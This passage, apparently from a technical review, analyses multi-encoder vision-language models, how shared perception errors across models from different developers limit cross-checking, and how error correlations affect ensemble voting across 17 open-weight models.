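Research models still fuse encoders. For example, *ABMAMBA* (2026), a video-captioning model, pairs SigLIP with DINOv2. But the leading open-weight families compared earlier each use a single encoder, apart from the encoder-free version of Gemma 4. Developers are also questioning whether they need a pretrained encoder. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, note that Kimi K3's developers trained its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and that Thinking Machines Lab has also built a model without an encoder.

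Brown and colleagues' own experiments suggest that fusion may help less in such models. They pretrained encoders with four objectives, one contrastive, one self-supervised and two based on captioning, then trained each further as part of a VLM. When pretraining took up to 15% of the total computation, all four gave results similar to those of an encoder trained from scratch with the language model. If the pretraining objective matters so little for accuracy after joint training, combining two objectives may not help much either. The models might still make different mistakes, which average scores don't measure.

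### How much does a fused model use each encoder?

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, tested fused models by switching encoders off. They replaced an encoder's features with zeros, without retraining the model, and measured its accuracy on 15 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into four groups: general questions, knowledge, reading text and charts (OCR), and vision-centric questions, which include MMVP. The Conditional Utilization Rate of an encoder is the share of the full model's accuracy that disappears when that encoder is off:

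$$u(E_i)=\frac{\text{acc}(\text{all encoders})-\text{acc}(\text{all except }E_i)}{\text{acc}(\text{all encoders})}$$

A rate near zero means the model does almost as well without the encoder, and a negative rate means the model does better without it. The Information Gap is the highest rate among a model's encoders minus the lowest, so a large gap means the model depends on some encoders much more than on others.

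The next table shows utilization rates for Cambrian-1, calculated from Wang and colleagues' benchmark scores. The 3B, 8B and 13B versions use the same four encoders with language models of different sizes.

| Encoder switched off | General, 8B | OCR and charts, 8B | Vision-centric, 8B | Vision-centric, 3B | Vision-centric, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 1.2% | 75.0% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
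| CLIP | 1.3% | 2.7% | 5.6% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| SigLIP | −2.7% | 3.0% | −16.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| DINOv2 | 1.2% | 1.9% | −1.4% | 6.2% | 3.8% |

The 8B model relies mainly on ConvNeXt to read text. Removing ConvNeXt lowers its OCR score by three-quarters, while removing any other encoder lowers it by at most about 3%. The Information Gap is therefore 73% for OCR, compared with 4% for general questions. The encoders are largely interchangeable for general questions, but turning off all four lowers the general score from 67.5 to 23.3.

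SigLIP appears to do serious harm only in the 8B version, where its rate is −16%. In the 3B and 13B versions, switching SigLIP off slightly lowers the vision-centric score. The full 8B model scores only 56.7 on these questions, compared with 64.6 for the 3B model and 65.2 for the 13B model, but switching SigLIP off raises its score to 65.8. The most likely explanation is a problem with this particular model, perhaps in how it learned to combine the features, rather than a general conflict between SigLIP and the other encoders.

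DINOv2 is the only self-supervised encoder in Cambrian-1. It matters more than CLIP or SigLIP on vision-centric questions in the 3B and 13B versions, which fits the idea that it supplies details they lack, but the effect is small. DINOv2 also has a low rate in the interleaved Mixture-of-Features model, at 3.8% on vision-centric questions and 1.6% on general ones, compared with 27% and 53% for CLIP.

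Eagle-X5 can lose several encoders with little effect if the right ones are removed. With the best choice of encoders to remove, Wang and colleagues' detailed results show it keeping 98.9% of its performance with two off and 96.2% with three off, although their introduction gives 96% with two off. The worst choice of three leaves only about 58%. Keeping just the two most useful encoders, EVA-02 and ConvNeXt, shortened training by about a third and cut the time to answer a yes-or-no question by 19.5%.

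### Does switching an encoder off measure its information?

Masking an encoder shows how much a trained model depends on it, not how much unique information it supplies. If two encoders both represent the letters on a sign, the language model may learn to read them from only one. Masking that encoder will then lower performance, even though the other encoder's features contain the same letters. Replacing features with zeros can also lower performance in itself, because the adapter never received such features in training.

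Wang and colleagues' results show clear signs of this second problem. Eagle-X4 8B Plus has four encoders, one of which, EVA-02, has a utilization rate of 93% on OCR. On general questions, the model scores 11.0 with only EVA-02 off, but 25.6 with all four encoders off. Three working encoders can't provide less information about a picture than none, so the zeros must have disrupted the model in some other way. The Mixture-of-Features model behaves similarly on vision-centric questions, scoring 43.5 with only DINOv2 on and 49.3 with both encoders off.

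Wang and colleagues also replaced the missing features with their mean, a more typical value than zero. On TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, Eagle-X4 8B Plus scored 66.3% with all its encoders on. With only EVA-02 on, it scored 10.7% when zeros replaced the other features and 66.0% when their mean did. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the other encoders are redundant, which seems right for this test. It also means that the zeros caused nearly all of the apparent loss.

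Changing the image avoids feeding the adapter such artificial features. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) measured how much worse a model predicts text when they replace its image with plain grey or with another image of the same type. For a small language model with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder, the error on document text rose by 0.82 nats (a unit of prediction error) with grey images and 0.89 with other documents, so the choice of replacement mattered little. They changed the input to the whole model, but a similar test of fusion could show one encoder a different photograph while the others receive the real one. The mismatch could itself confuse the model, however.

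Retraining is a more direct test than masking. In *Beyond Encoder Accumulation*, Ding, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model for each of the 31 possible combinations of Eagle-X5's five encoders, using the same language model and training procedure. Their Necessity score is the drop in accuracy when a model is trained without an encoder and can learn to use the others instead. The table compares these drops with Wang and colleagues' masking results, both as a share of the full model's score.

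| Encoder removed | OCR, masked | OCR, retrained | Vision-centric, masked | Vision-centric, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 30.3% | 8.9% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| EVA-02 | 13.3% | 0.5% | 17.3% | 3.8% |
| Pix2Struct | 4.2% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| CLIP | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 3.0% |
| SAM | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

Masking encoders in a finished model greatly exaggerates the importance of the ones the model relies on most. EVA-02 seems vital for vision-centric questions when it is masked, but a model trained without it loses only 3.8%. Masking understates the importance of CLIP, which looks useless on these questions even though a model trained without it loses 3.0%. It also understates how well EVA-02 works alone, giving an OCR score of 10.7 when the other encoders are masked, compared with 52.0 for a model retrained with only EVA-02.

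The main conclusion about redundancy still holds after retraining. All five encoders together averaged 62.5 over 16 benchmarks, the best pair 62.3, and ConvNeXt alone 61.3. Ding and colleagues trained each combination only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be random. Extra encoders helped most on vision-centric questions, where ConvNeXt alone scored 59.4, the best pair 61.5, and all five 62.6.

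The best pair was CLIP and ConvNeXt, both CLIP-type encoders, and their features were more alike than those of most other pairings with CLIP. Ding and colleagues measured this similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two networks arrange a set of images in the same way and near 0 when their arrangements are unrelated. On general questions, CKA was 0.85 for CLIP and ConvNeXt but 0.66 for CLIP and Pix2Struct. The less similar pair, CLIP and Pix2Struct, complemented each other better. Their fused model scored 59.9, which was 5.6 points above the better of the two alone, while CLIP and ConvNeXt gained only 1.0 point. CLIP and ConvNeXt still scored higher because ConvNeXt was so strong by itself.

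A builder who chooses encoders for accuracy may therefore end up with two similar ones. Ding and colleagues couldn't test whether a DINO-style encoder would have changed the ranking, because Eagle-X5 doesn't include one. They also tested only one language model and one way of fusing features.

### Fusion still produces one answer

Even when DINOv2 supplies a detail that CLIP dropped, the adapter can lose it or the language model can fail to use it. The user sees only one answer and can't tell from it whether CLIP and DINOv2 supported the same conclusion.

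Fusion can also make a separate grader less useful, because the model and the grader no longer rely on such different features. Suppose a CLIP-based VLM misreads 100 of 1,000 pictures, and a grader that uses DINOv2 catches 60 of those mistakes and misses 40. Adding DINOv2 to the VLM then lets it correct 50 of its mistakes, all of them among the 60 that the grader used to catch.

| | VLM with CLIP | VLM with CLIP and DINOv2 |
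|---|---|---|
| Pictures misread | 100 | 50 |
| Mistakes the grader catches | 60 | 10 |
| Mistakes the grader misses | 40 | 40 |
| Conditional miss rate | 40% | 80% |

The model is twice as reliable, and the builder has fewer flagged pictures to deal with. But the number of undetected mistakes hasn't changed, so the grader now misses a larger share of the remaining mistakes. This example is deliberately extreme. Fusion would probably also correct some mistakes that the grader misses, because the combined features can contain information that neither encoder supplies alone. The conditional miss rate could then rise less, or even fall, and we can't tell from accuracy alone how it has changed.

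The same problem arises if the builder also adds both encoders to the grader. Ding and colleagues found that models with more encoders in common passed more similar features to their language models. The average similarity after the adapter, measured by CKA, rose from 0.75 for models that shared one encoder to 0.85 for those that shared four. Similar features give the two language models less chance to disagree, though they don't necessarily lead to the same mistakes.

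Ding and colleagues' 31 models answered the same benchmark questions, so their answers could show directly whether models with different encoders fail on different questions. All 31 use the same language model, so a count of shared errors would isolate the effect of changing the encoders. The published results give average scores for each model but don't include that count.

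## Which simple visual failures do models from different developers share?

Builders who use commercial models can't choose the vision encoder, but they can choose a second model from another developer. Many tests show models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic failing at things people find trivial. These results can mean that all the models score low, fail on the same images, or give the same wrong answer, and low scores alone don't show that the models fail together.

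### Low scores, shared failures and identical answers

Low scores say little about overlap. In *BabyVision* (2026), a test of visual skills that young children have, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both scored 67.9% on logic patterns. Each failed on 32.1% of these questions, but they could have failed on exactly the same ones or on completely different ones. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the scores guarantee only that

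$$\max(0,\;p_1+p_2-1)\ \le\ P(\text{both wrong})\ \le\ \min(p_1,\,p_2)$$

Two models are certain to share some failures only when their error rates add up to more than 100%. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50.0% on the depth questions in the benchmark PerceptionBench. Both models seem weak on depth, but each might be right on nearly every question the other gets wrong.

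When two models fail on the same image, a cross-check may still catch the error if their wrong answers differ, because the builder can see the disagreement and look again. If they give the same wrong answer, the cross-check misses the error and a majority vote selects that answer.

Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) show examples of both in *HumanSightBench*. They asked models from four developers each question three times, and every answer in this table is wrong.

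| Question | Right answer | GPT-6 Astra | Seed-Evolving | Qwen-3.8-Max | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is written in the speech bubble? | cirto | Grito, all three times | Grito, all three times | grito, all three times | Grito, all three times |
| Where is the fox looking? | left | at the observer, all three times | at the observer, all three times | at the observer, all three times | at the observer, all three times |
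| Which animal is hidden in the stripes? | panda | cat, cat, tiger | tiger, tiger, fox | cat, all three times | tiger, cat, tiger |
| How many rings match the marked one? | 106 | 56, 78, 121 | 171, 150, 150 | 39, 34, 28 | 20, 18, 16 |

Comparing any two of these models would reveal the problem with the rings but not with the fox. It would also miss the misspelt word, because all four models replaced it with "grito", Spanish for "shout", a word one would expect in a bubble of that shape. Su and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate kinds of failure, so the examples don't show how often each kind occurs.

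### Simple tests that leading models now mostly pass

The best-known test of elementary vision is BlindTest, introduced in *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024). Its seven tasks use plain shapes. Models count the crossings of two lines, say whether two circles touch or overlap, name the circled letter in a word, and count overlapping circles or pentagons. They also count nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and the coloured paths between two stations on a simplified subway map. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues expected people to score 100%, but four leading models averaged 58.1%. Scores ranged from 45.7% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 77.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and random guessing would have scored 24%.

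The models did badly on the same kinds of image. They did much better when the shapes were further apart, and some then scored close to 100%. But the failures were less universal than the average score suggests. On overlapping pentagons, GPT-4o scored 20%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 24% and Claude 3 Sonnet 2%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 78%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore got right at least three-quarters of the pentagon images that Claude 3 Sonnet got wrong. On this task, the newer Anthropic model would have been a far better check on Claude 3 Sonnet than a rival developer's model from the same period.

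By 2026, BlindTest scores varied widely between developers and no longer showed a weakness common to all of them. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026), ByteDance's report on its own models, gives scores of 77.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, 84.2% for GPT-5.2, 97.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 98.6% for Seed2.0 Pro. Gemini therefore fails on 2.5% of the test and Claude on 22.8%, so Gemini misses at most 11% of the images that Claude misses. Claude, however, could fail on every image that Gemini gets wrong, in which case it would be no use as a check on Gemini.

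MMVP, the benchmark of CLIP-blind pairs on which GPT-4V scored 38.7% in 2023, also seems to be largely saturated now. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes it and similar tests this way, and ByteDance's recent comparisons of perception use harder tests.

Descriptions of whole scenes have improved even more clearly. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI Models* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) compared nine models from 2017 to 2025, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, on 100 everyday photographs and 100 film frames that show complicated social situations. For each image, 20 people each wrote a description, and other people chose the best one as the standard. On the film frames, the four oldest models' descriptions were much worse than even the lowest-ranked human ones. Descriptions by the five multimodal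 language models, from GPT-4 onwards, came close to the highest-ranked human ones.

Murlidaran and Eckstein also sorted the models' errors into five types. The newer models almost never overlooked objects, misnamed them, invented them, or left out ones that mattered to the scene, but they still showed the fifth type, called spatial dependence. Murlidaran and Eckstein covered about a third of each image at a time and measured how much the description changed. The parts that mattered most to a model were sometimes not the parts that mattered most to people. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a model can reach the right description from different evidence.

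These results are good evidence that leading models rarely make, and so rarely share, gross errors about ordinary scenes. They are much weaker evidence about small details, because the prompt asked for one sentence and told the models to leave out objects that didn't help to explain the scene. A model could correctly describe a dog chasing a ball and still be wrong about which way the dog faces. Murlidaran and Eckstein would not have found such an error, because they asked follow-up questions only where a description departed from the human ones.

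### Altered pictures and the usual answer

The clearest evidence that models from different developers give the same wrong answer comes from pictures that contradict common knowledge. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on edited pictures of familiar things. The researchers gave a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, then asked models to count the legs or stripes. They also altered flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions. A seventh task used grids in which one cell broke the pattern around it. People reviewed the generated images and rejected any that were poor or debatable.

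Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three OpenAI models: GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.1%, and 75.7% of their answers were the usual but wrong one, such as four legs for the puma. That share varied little between models, from 73.7% to 76.8%.

The rates set a minimum on how often the models agreed on the wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the usual answer on 76.8% of questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 76.6%, so both gave it on at least 53%. GPT-4.1 also gave it on 76.6%, and a majority vote across the Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models would have returned the usual wrong answer on at least 65% of questions. This follows because the three rates add up to 230%. If two or more models gave the usual answer on a share x of the questions, the total can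 be at most 3x + (1 − x), so x must be at least 65%.

The models' errors overlapped most on pictures of animals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet miscounted the legs in every altered picture. Across the five models, 94% of wrong leg counts were the normal number for the animal. The published rates imply that Gemini and Claude both gave that number at least 85% of the time.

Vo and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions that resemble a grader's task, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models wrongly answered yes about 75% of the time. The rate was 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 77% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74% for GPT-4.1, so switching to a grader from a different developer would have made little difference.

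Vo and colleagues found that telling the models to double-check raised accuracy by only 2.7 points. Across five runs of the same questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini repeated their most common answer 93% of the time. Removing the background raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of usual answers from 76% to 35%. The share of other wrong answers rose from about 7% to about 27%. This makes the remaining errors easier to catch, because models that err in different ways are more likely to disagree.

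Models can get the expected answer from the image itself, not only from general knowledge. Vo and colleagues invented the grid patterns for their test, so no model could have learned them from the web. When models gave the wrong count for the odd cell, 56% of those answers matched the count that would fit the surrounding pattern.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), a later test, finds the same failure. It sorts answers about altered pictures into right answers, wrong answers that follow the usual expectation, and other wrong answers. The table shows its results for counting.

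| Model | Right | Usual but wrong | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.1% | 84.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.5% | 73.7% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 13.0% | 85.8% | 1.2% |

When these models miscount an altered picture, they nearly always give the usual number, so two models that miscount the same picture will nearly always give the same wrong answer. By the same arithmetic as before, a majority vote of the three would return the usual wrong number on at least 72% of the pictures. The problem is smaller in other domains. On altered pictures from industry, GPT-5 was right 85.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 67.3%, so each may be right on some pictures that the other gets wrong.

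Pictures that contradict expectations are rare in ordinary use, so the usual answer is usually right. GPT-5 scored 93.2% on the unaltered counting pictures. If one counting picture in 100 contradicted expectations, GPT-5 would get about 0.8% of all the pictures wrong by giving the usual answer and about 6.7% wrong for other reasons. The first group is smaller, but a second model would catch very few of those errors. However, builders who use VLMs to find defects, forgeries or misprints are looking for the pictures that contradict expectations.

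Models differ more on altered pictures than they used to. Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which scored 30.7%, and xAI's Grok-4, which scored 17.7%. Grok-4 was no more accurate than the earlier models, but it gave the usual answer only 54% of the time. It made more mistakes of other kinds, and comparing its answers with another model's would be more likely to expose those.

A small model with different training can also be a useful check. Moondream-2B, which has two billion parameters and was trained to count, got 74% of the altered animals right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got all of them wrong, so Moondream would have corrected 74% of their mistakes. But it scored 0% on the grids, so it was not a good general check.

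The leading models have since improved a great deal. *Seed2.0 Model Card* gives scores on the altered-picture test of 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 28.0% for GPT-5.2, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77.4% for Seed2.0 Pro. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* page lists higher scores for newer models, with 42.8% for GPT-5.4, 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.6% for the April 2026 version of Seed2.0 Lite. These three newer models score high enough that any two of them could now fail on entirely different test items.

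### What the best models still get wrong

Researchers have responded to rising scores with harder tests that people still find easy. Zhang and colleagues built ActiveVision, a set of 85 questions that require looking back and forth across an image. The tasks include counting scattered objects, following a tangled rope, and finding small differences between two panels. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the six models tested in mid-2026 scored between 2.4% and 10.6%.

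| Model | Right, of 85 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 |

The six models together gave only 30 right answers, so at least 55 of the 85 questions went unsolved. Zhang and colleagues found that the questions each model solved overlapped only weakly, and no question was solved by all six. The error correlation may therefore be quite low, but that doesn't make a second opinion useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on almost every question, so it must have failed on at least 71 of the 76 that GPT-5.5 got wrong.

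All the models also undercounted crowded scenes, and by more as the number of objects grew. Two models that undercount may still give different totals, so comparing them could reveal the error. Tasks that ask which parts of two panels differ are more worrying, because two models that miss the same difference give the same wrong answer, that the panels match at that point. At their highest settings, Claude Fable 5 missed 88% of the real differences and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 83%, so at least 71% were missed by both.

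When the models could write and run image-processing code, Claude Fable 5 solved 43 questions and GPT-5.5 solved 32. Both must have failed on at least 10 of the same questions, compared with at least 73 without code. Code worked best where a program could crop and measure shapes, and poorly on tangled lines. None of the three coding agents tested could count tangled loops.

HumanSightBench is larger and gives a direct count of shared failures. Su and colleagues collected 2,876 questions, keeping a question only if three annotators all answered it correctly and a model couldn't answer it from the text alone. They gave each of eight models from five developers three attempts at each question, and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. GPT-6 Astra solved the most, at 65.6%, and Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max solved 63.9%.

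All eight models failed on 461 questions (16.0%) in all three attempts. The next table compares such shared failures with what independent errors would produce. Su and colleagues counted the shared failures before they updated the results for GPT-6 Astra, so the last column multiplies the published failure rates of only the other seven models. Including GPT-6 Astra's rate could only lower those figures.

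| Questions | All eight models failed | Most expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.0% | 1.5% |
| Counting | 61.8% | 33% |
| Reading the content of text | 37.2% | 8% |
| Visual reasoning | 28.1% | 7% |
| Recognising contours | 24.6% | 4% |

The models fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent, even within one kind of question. Some counting questions involve many more objects than others, which explains part of the excess, much as Eckhardt and Lee's theory predicts. But people found all these questions easy, so the difficulty is specific to models.

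Su and colleagues removed questions that models could already answer reliably, so the 16% doesn't apply to everyday pictures. The eight models include two each from OpenAI, Alibaba and the developer of GLM, and none from Anthropic, Google or xAI. The 16% counts failures without showing how often the models gave the same wrong answer, as they did about the fox, or different ones, as they did about the rings.

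### Are the remaining errors more or less shared?

Published scores put limits on how much two models' failures can overlap. The table covers a hypothetical setup in which a Google model checks an OpenAI model's answer by answering the same question. The last column gives the range of conditional miss rates that the scores allow.

| Test | OpenAI model and its error rate | Google model and its error rate | Possible conditional miss rate |
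|---|---|---|---|
| BlindTest, 2024 | GPT-4o, 49.8% | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 41.5% | 0–83% |
| BlindTest, 2026 | GPT-5.2, 15.8% | Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5% | 0–16% |
| Altered pictures, 2025 | o3, 81.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84.0% | 80–100% |
| Altered pictures, 2026 | GPT-5.4, 57.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26.5% | 0–46% |
| PerceptionBench counting, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 37.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 43.1% | 0–100% |
| ActiveVision, 2026 | GPT-5.5, 89.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 94.1% | 93–100% |

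On the older tests, the stronger model now repeats a smaller share of the weaker model's errors. In 2025, a Google model would have been wrong on at least 80% of the altered pictures that o3 got wrong. A newer Google model is wrong on at most 46% of those that GPT-5.4 gets wrong. The overlap fell because the newer Google model is more accurate, and we can't tell from the scores whether a different developer's training also helps.

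If GPT-5.4 checks Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger model, on altered pictures, the scores are consistent with it missing anywhere from 0% to 100% of Gemini's errors. It would miss 57% if the two models' errors were independent. The true figure is probably higher, because pictures that the stronger model still gets wrong are likely to be hard for the other one too. Image classifiers showed the same pattern as they improved. Shared errors can therefore become rarer overall while making up a larger share of the best model's remaining errors.

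Whether models that make such errors also give the same wrong answer seems to depend on the task. When a picture contradicts a strong expectation, models from different developers tend to give the same expected answer instead of reporting what is shown. Their answers may be far apart when they have to count a hundred rings, so disagreement is a good warning of error there. Su and colleagues have released their questions, so researchers could run Claude, Gemini and Grok on them and count how often each pair of developers' models gives the same wrong answer and how often they give different ones.

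## How many independent opinions does a panel of model families hold?

Two models' overall test scores only put limits on how much their failures overlap. To measure the overlap, we need each model's score on every question. Bugaud collected these scores for 17 open-weight VLMs and calculated how strongly their errors correlate within and across model families. We can use these correlations to estimate how many more mistakes a builder would catch by choosing the second model from a different family.

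### Seventeen models from eight families

The panel has 17 models: five versions of Qwen2.5-VL, two models each from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Molmo, LLaVA and Idefics families, and one each from Pixtral and Phi. They answered short questions from three benchmarks. VQAv2 has yes-or-no, number and other questions about photographs, TextVQA requires reading text in the image, and GQA's questions are generated from lists of the objects in each picture and their relations. Bugaud then correlated the two models' question-by-question scores in each of the 136 possible pairs.

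| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20,001 | 5,000 | 12,578 |
| Error correlation within families | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Error correlation across families | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Participation ratio, 17 models | 2.86 | 3.59 | 2.49 |
| Kish's number, 17 models | 1.75 | 1.98 | 1.61 |
| Kish's number, one model per family | 1.70 | 1.90 | 1.58 |
| Conditional miss rate at 10% error, same family | 70% | 63% | 76% |
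| Conditional miss rate at 10% error, other family | 58% | 51% | 62% |

In the last five rows, Kish's numbers and the miss rates are calculated from the correlations, not taken directly from the study. Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 pictures. With the VQAv2 correlations, a second model from the same family would catch about 30 of those errors, and one from another family would catch about 42. A fully independent model with the same accuracy would catch 90. Changing families therefore closes about a fifth of the gap between a same-family model and an independent one.

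These miss rates are only an illustration. The formula assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, but VQAv2 and TextVQA give partial credit for answers that only a few of the ten annotators gave. The models' accuracy also ranges from 60% to 86% on VQAv2, and a partner's accuracy can matter more than its family.

The largest Qwen2.5-VL model has a 17% error rate on VQAv2. Assuming the average correlations, an equally accurate partner would miss 73% of the Qwen model's errors if it came from the same family and 61% if it came from another. Molmo2, with a 14% error rate, would miss 54%. Idefics3, with a 22% error rate, would miss 71%, so it would catch only slightly more of them than the same-family partner.

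### Fewer than two voters or nearly three?

Bugaud uses the participation ratio and concludes that the 17 models are worth between 2.5 and 3.6 independent voters. Kish's formula gives two at most. The reason is easiest to see in a panel with one model from each of the eight families and a correlation of 0.53 between every pair. Its correlation matrix has one large eigenvalue, 1 + 7 × 0.53 = 4.71, for the pattern in which all eight models are wrong together. The other seven eigenvalues are 1 − 0.53 = 0.47 each. They belong to patterns in which the families differ, for example when Molmo2 is wrong and Pixtral is right. The two measures are then

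$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{8}{4.71}=1.7,\qquad \text{PR}=\frac{8^2}{4.71^2+7\times 0.47^2}=2.7$$

Averaging the eight models' errors cancels the differences between families and leaves the shared pattern unchanged, so Kish's formula depends only on the large eigenvalue. The participation ratio also counts the seven small ones to some extent. Kish's number is the better guide for a builder who gives every model an equal vote. The differences between families become useful only if the builder can tell which family to trust on a particular question.

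By Kish's measure, two models from different families count as 1.31 independent voters, compared with 1.20 for two from the same family. Three models from different families count as 1.46 and eight as 1.70. If the correlation between families stayed the same, adding more families could never raise the count above 1.89. Adding the other nine models in the panel to those eight raises it only from 1.70 to 1.75.

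### What voting gained

The next table shows the accuracy of different ways of combining the models. A calibrated vote weights each model by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its accuracy. On VQAv2, this gives Molmo2's vote more than four times the weight of Phi-4's.

| | VQAv2 | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 86.3% | 82.9% | 64.3% |
| Majority of all 17 | 86.3% | 85.7% | 63.7% |
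| Calibrated vote, all 17 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 64.0% |
| Calibrated vote, best model of each family | 86.6% | 85.1% | 64.0% |
| Family-level vote | 86.6% | 85.3% | 64.2% |
| Learned scoring of answers | 87.4% | 86.5% | 66.5% |
| Always choosing the best of the 17 answers | 95.1% | 94.2% | 83.4% |

On VQAv2, a simple majority vote of 17 models did no better than Molmo2 alone, and on GQA it did slightly worse than the best model. Voting helped most on TextVQA, where errors were least correlated.

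A panel with one model per family nearly matched the full panel on VQAv2 and equalled it on GQA, as expected from Kish's numbers, but scored 0.7 points lower on TextVQA. The smaller panel left out two Qwen2.5-VL models that read text better than any model from another family, so their extra votes helped even though their errors were similar.

A panel of four models from four families scored 87.2% on VQAv2, higher than the full panel of 17. Bugaud attributes the full panel's lower score to redundant models, but that panel also includes the two weakest models, InternVL3 and Phi-4, which would lower its accuracy even if their errors were independent.

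### Giving each family one vote

Family-level voting tries to stop a large family from dominating. Each family f first takes a calibrated vote among its own models, and the families then vote with weights based on the accuracy P_f of their internal votes:

$$\hat a_f=\arg\max_a\sum_{m\in f} w_m\,\mathbf 1[a_m=a],\qquad \hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_f \log\frac{P_f}{1-P_f}\;\mathbf 1[\hat a_f=a]$$

Here a_m is model m's answer, w_m is its weight, and the symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

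Setting the weights aside, suppose a picture shows three dogs. All the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and Idefics models answer "four", and the rest answer "three". An ordinary majority vote returns "four" by nine votes to eight, but a vote by family returns "three" by five to three. If the picture showed four dogs and the models gave the same answers, the family vote would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

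Bugaud calls a question misleading if the best single model gets it right and the ordinary vote gets it wrong. These questions make up 2.5% of VQAv2, 1.5% of TextVQA and 6.5% of GQA. The ordinary vote scores 0% on them by definition, so no other rule can do worse. Family-level voting scored 26.0%, 18.3% and 23.7%, respectively. These gains have to be weighed against any accuracy lost on the other questions. The table gives the VQAv2 results, with the last column calculated from the share of questions in each group.

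| VQAv2 questions | Share | Best model | Ordinary vote | Family-level vote | Effect on overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models right | 41.6% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 98.0% | +0.04 points |
| Best model and vote right | 47.7% | 91.5% | 91.7% | 90.2% | −0.72 |
| Misleading | 2.5% | 78.9% | 0% | 26.0% | +0.65 |
| Best model wrong, some others right | 7.1% | 0% | 30.6% | 29.5% | −0.08 |
| All models wrong | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

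Family-level voting lost 1.5 points on nearly half the questions, which slightly outweighed its gain of 26 points on the few misleading ones. It corrected 375 wrong answers but changed 404 right answers to wrong ones. It helped a little on number questions and hurt on open-ended ones.

Results on the misleading questions also suggest that the size of the Qwen2.5-VL family isn't the main problem. Its five votes out of 17 aren't a majority, although they can win if the other models split their votes. A wrong answer usually wins only if some models from other families choose it too. Even when each family had only one vote, the panel scored 26% on questions where the best model alone scored 79%.

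Bugaud also tested two gentler corrections. The first gave stronger families extra weight, which raised VQAv2 accuracy to 87.2% but did not help on TextVQA, where InternVL3 and Phi-4 scored below 50%. The second roughly halved the weight of each Qwen2.5-VL model, made smaller cuts for the two-model families, and gave a bonus to families with a strong member. It improved on the calibrated vote by 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three benchmarks.

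The largest gains came from a small classifier that scores each candidate answer, using features such as how many models and families gave that answer and how accurate those models are. On GQA it raised accuracy by 2.45 points over the calibrated vote, so the differences between families contain some usable information. But training it requires questions with known answers. Since answer length is one of its features, it may also have learned which phrasings tend to match the benchmark's answer key.

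Better weighting helped much less in Kohli's panel of text judges, where the methods tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

### Near-copies, weak models and doubtful labels

The difference between 0.67 and 0.53 doesn't cleanly measure the effect of changing model families. Ten of the 15 same-family pairs are from Qwen2.5-VL. At least four of the 15 compare versions of a single model: three fine-tuned copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and one Molmo2 model run with two prompts. Two separately trained models from one family might share fewer errors than these versions do.

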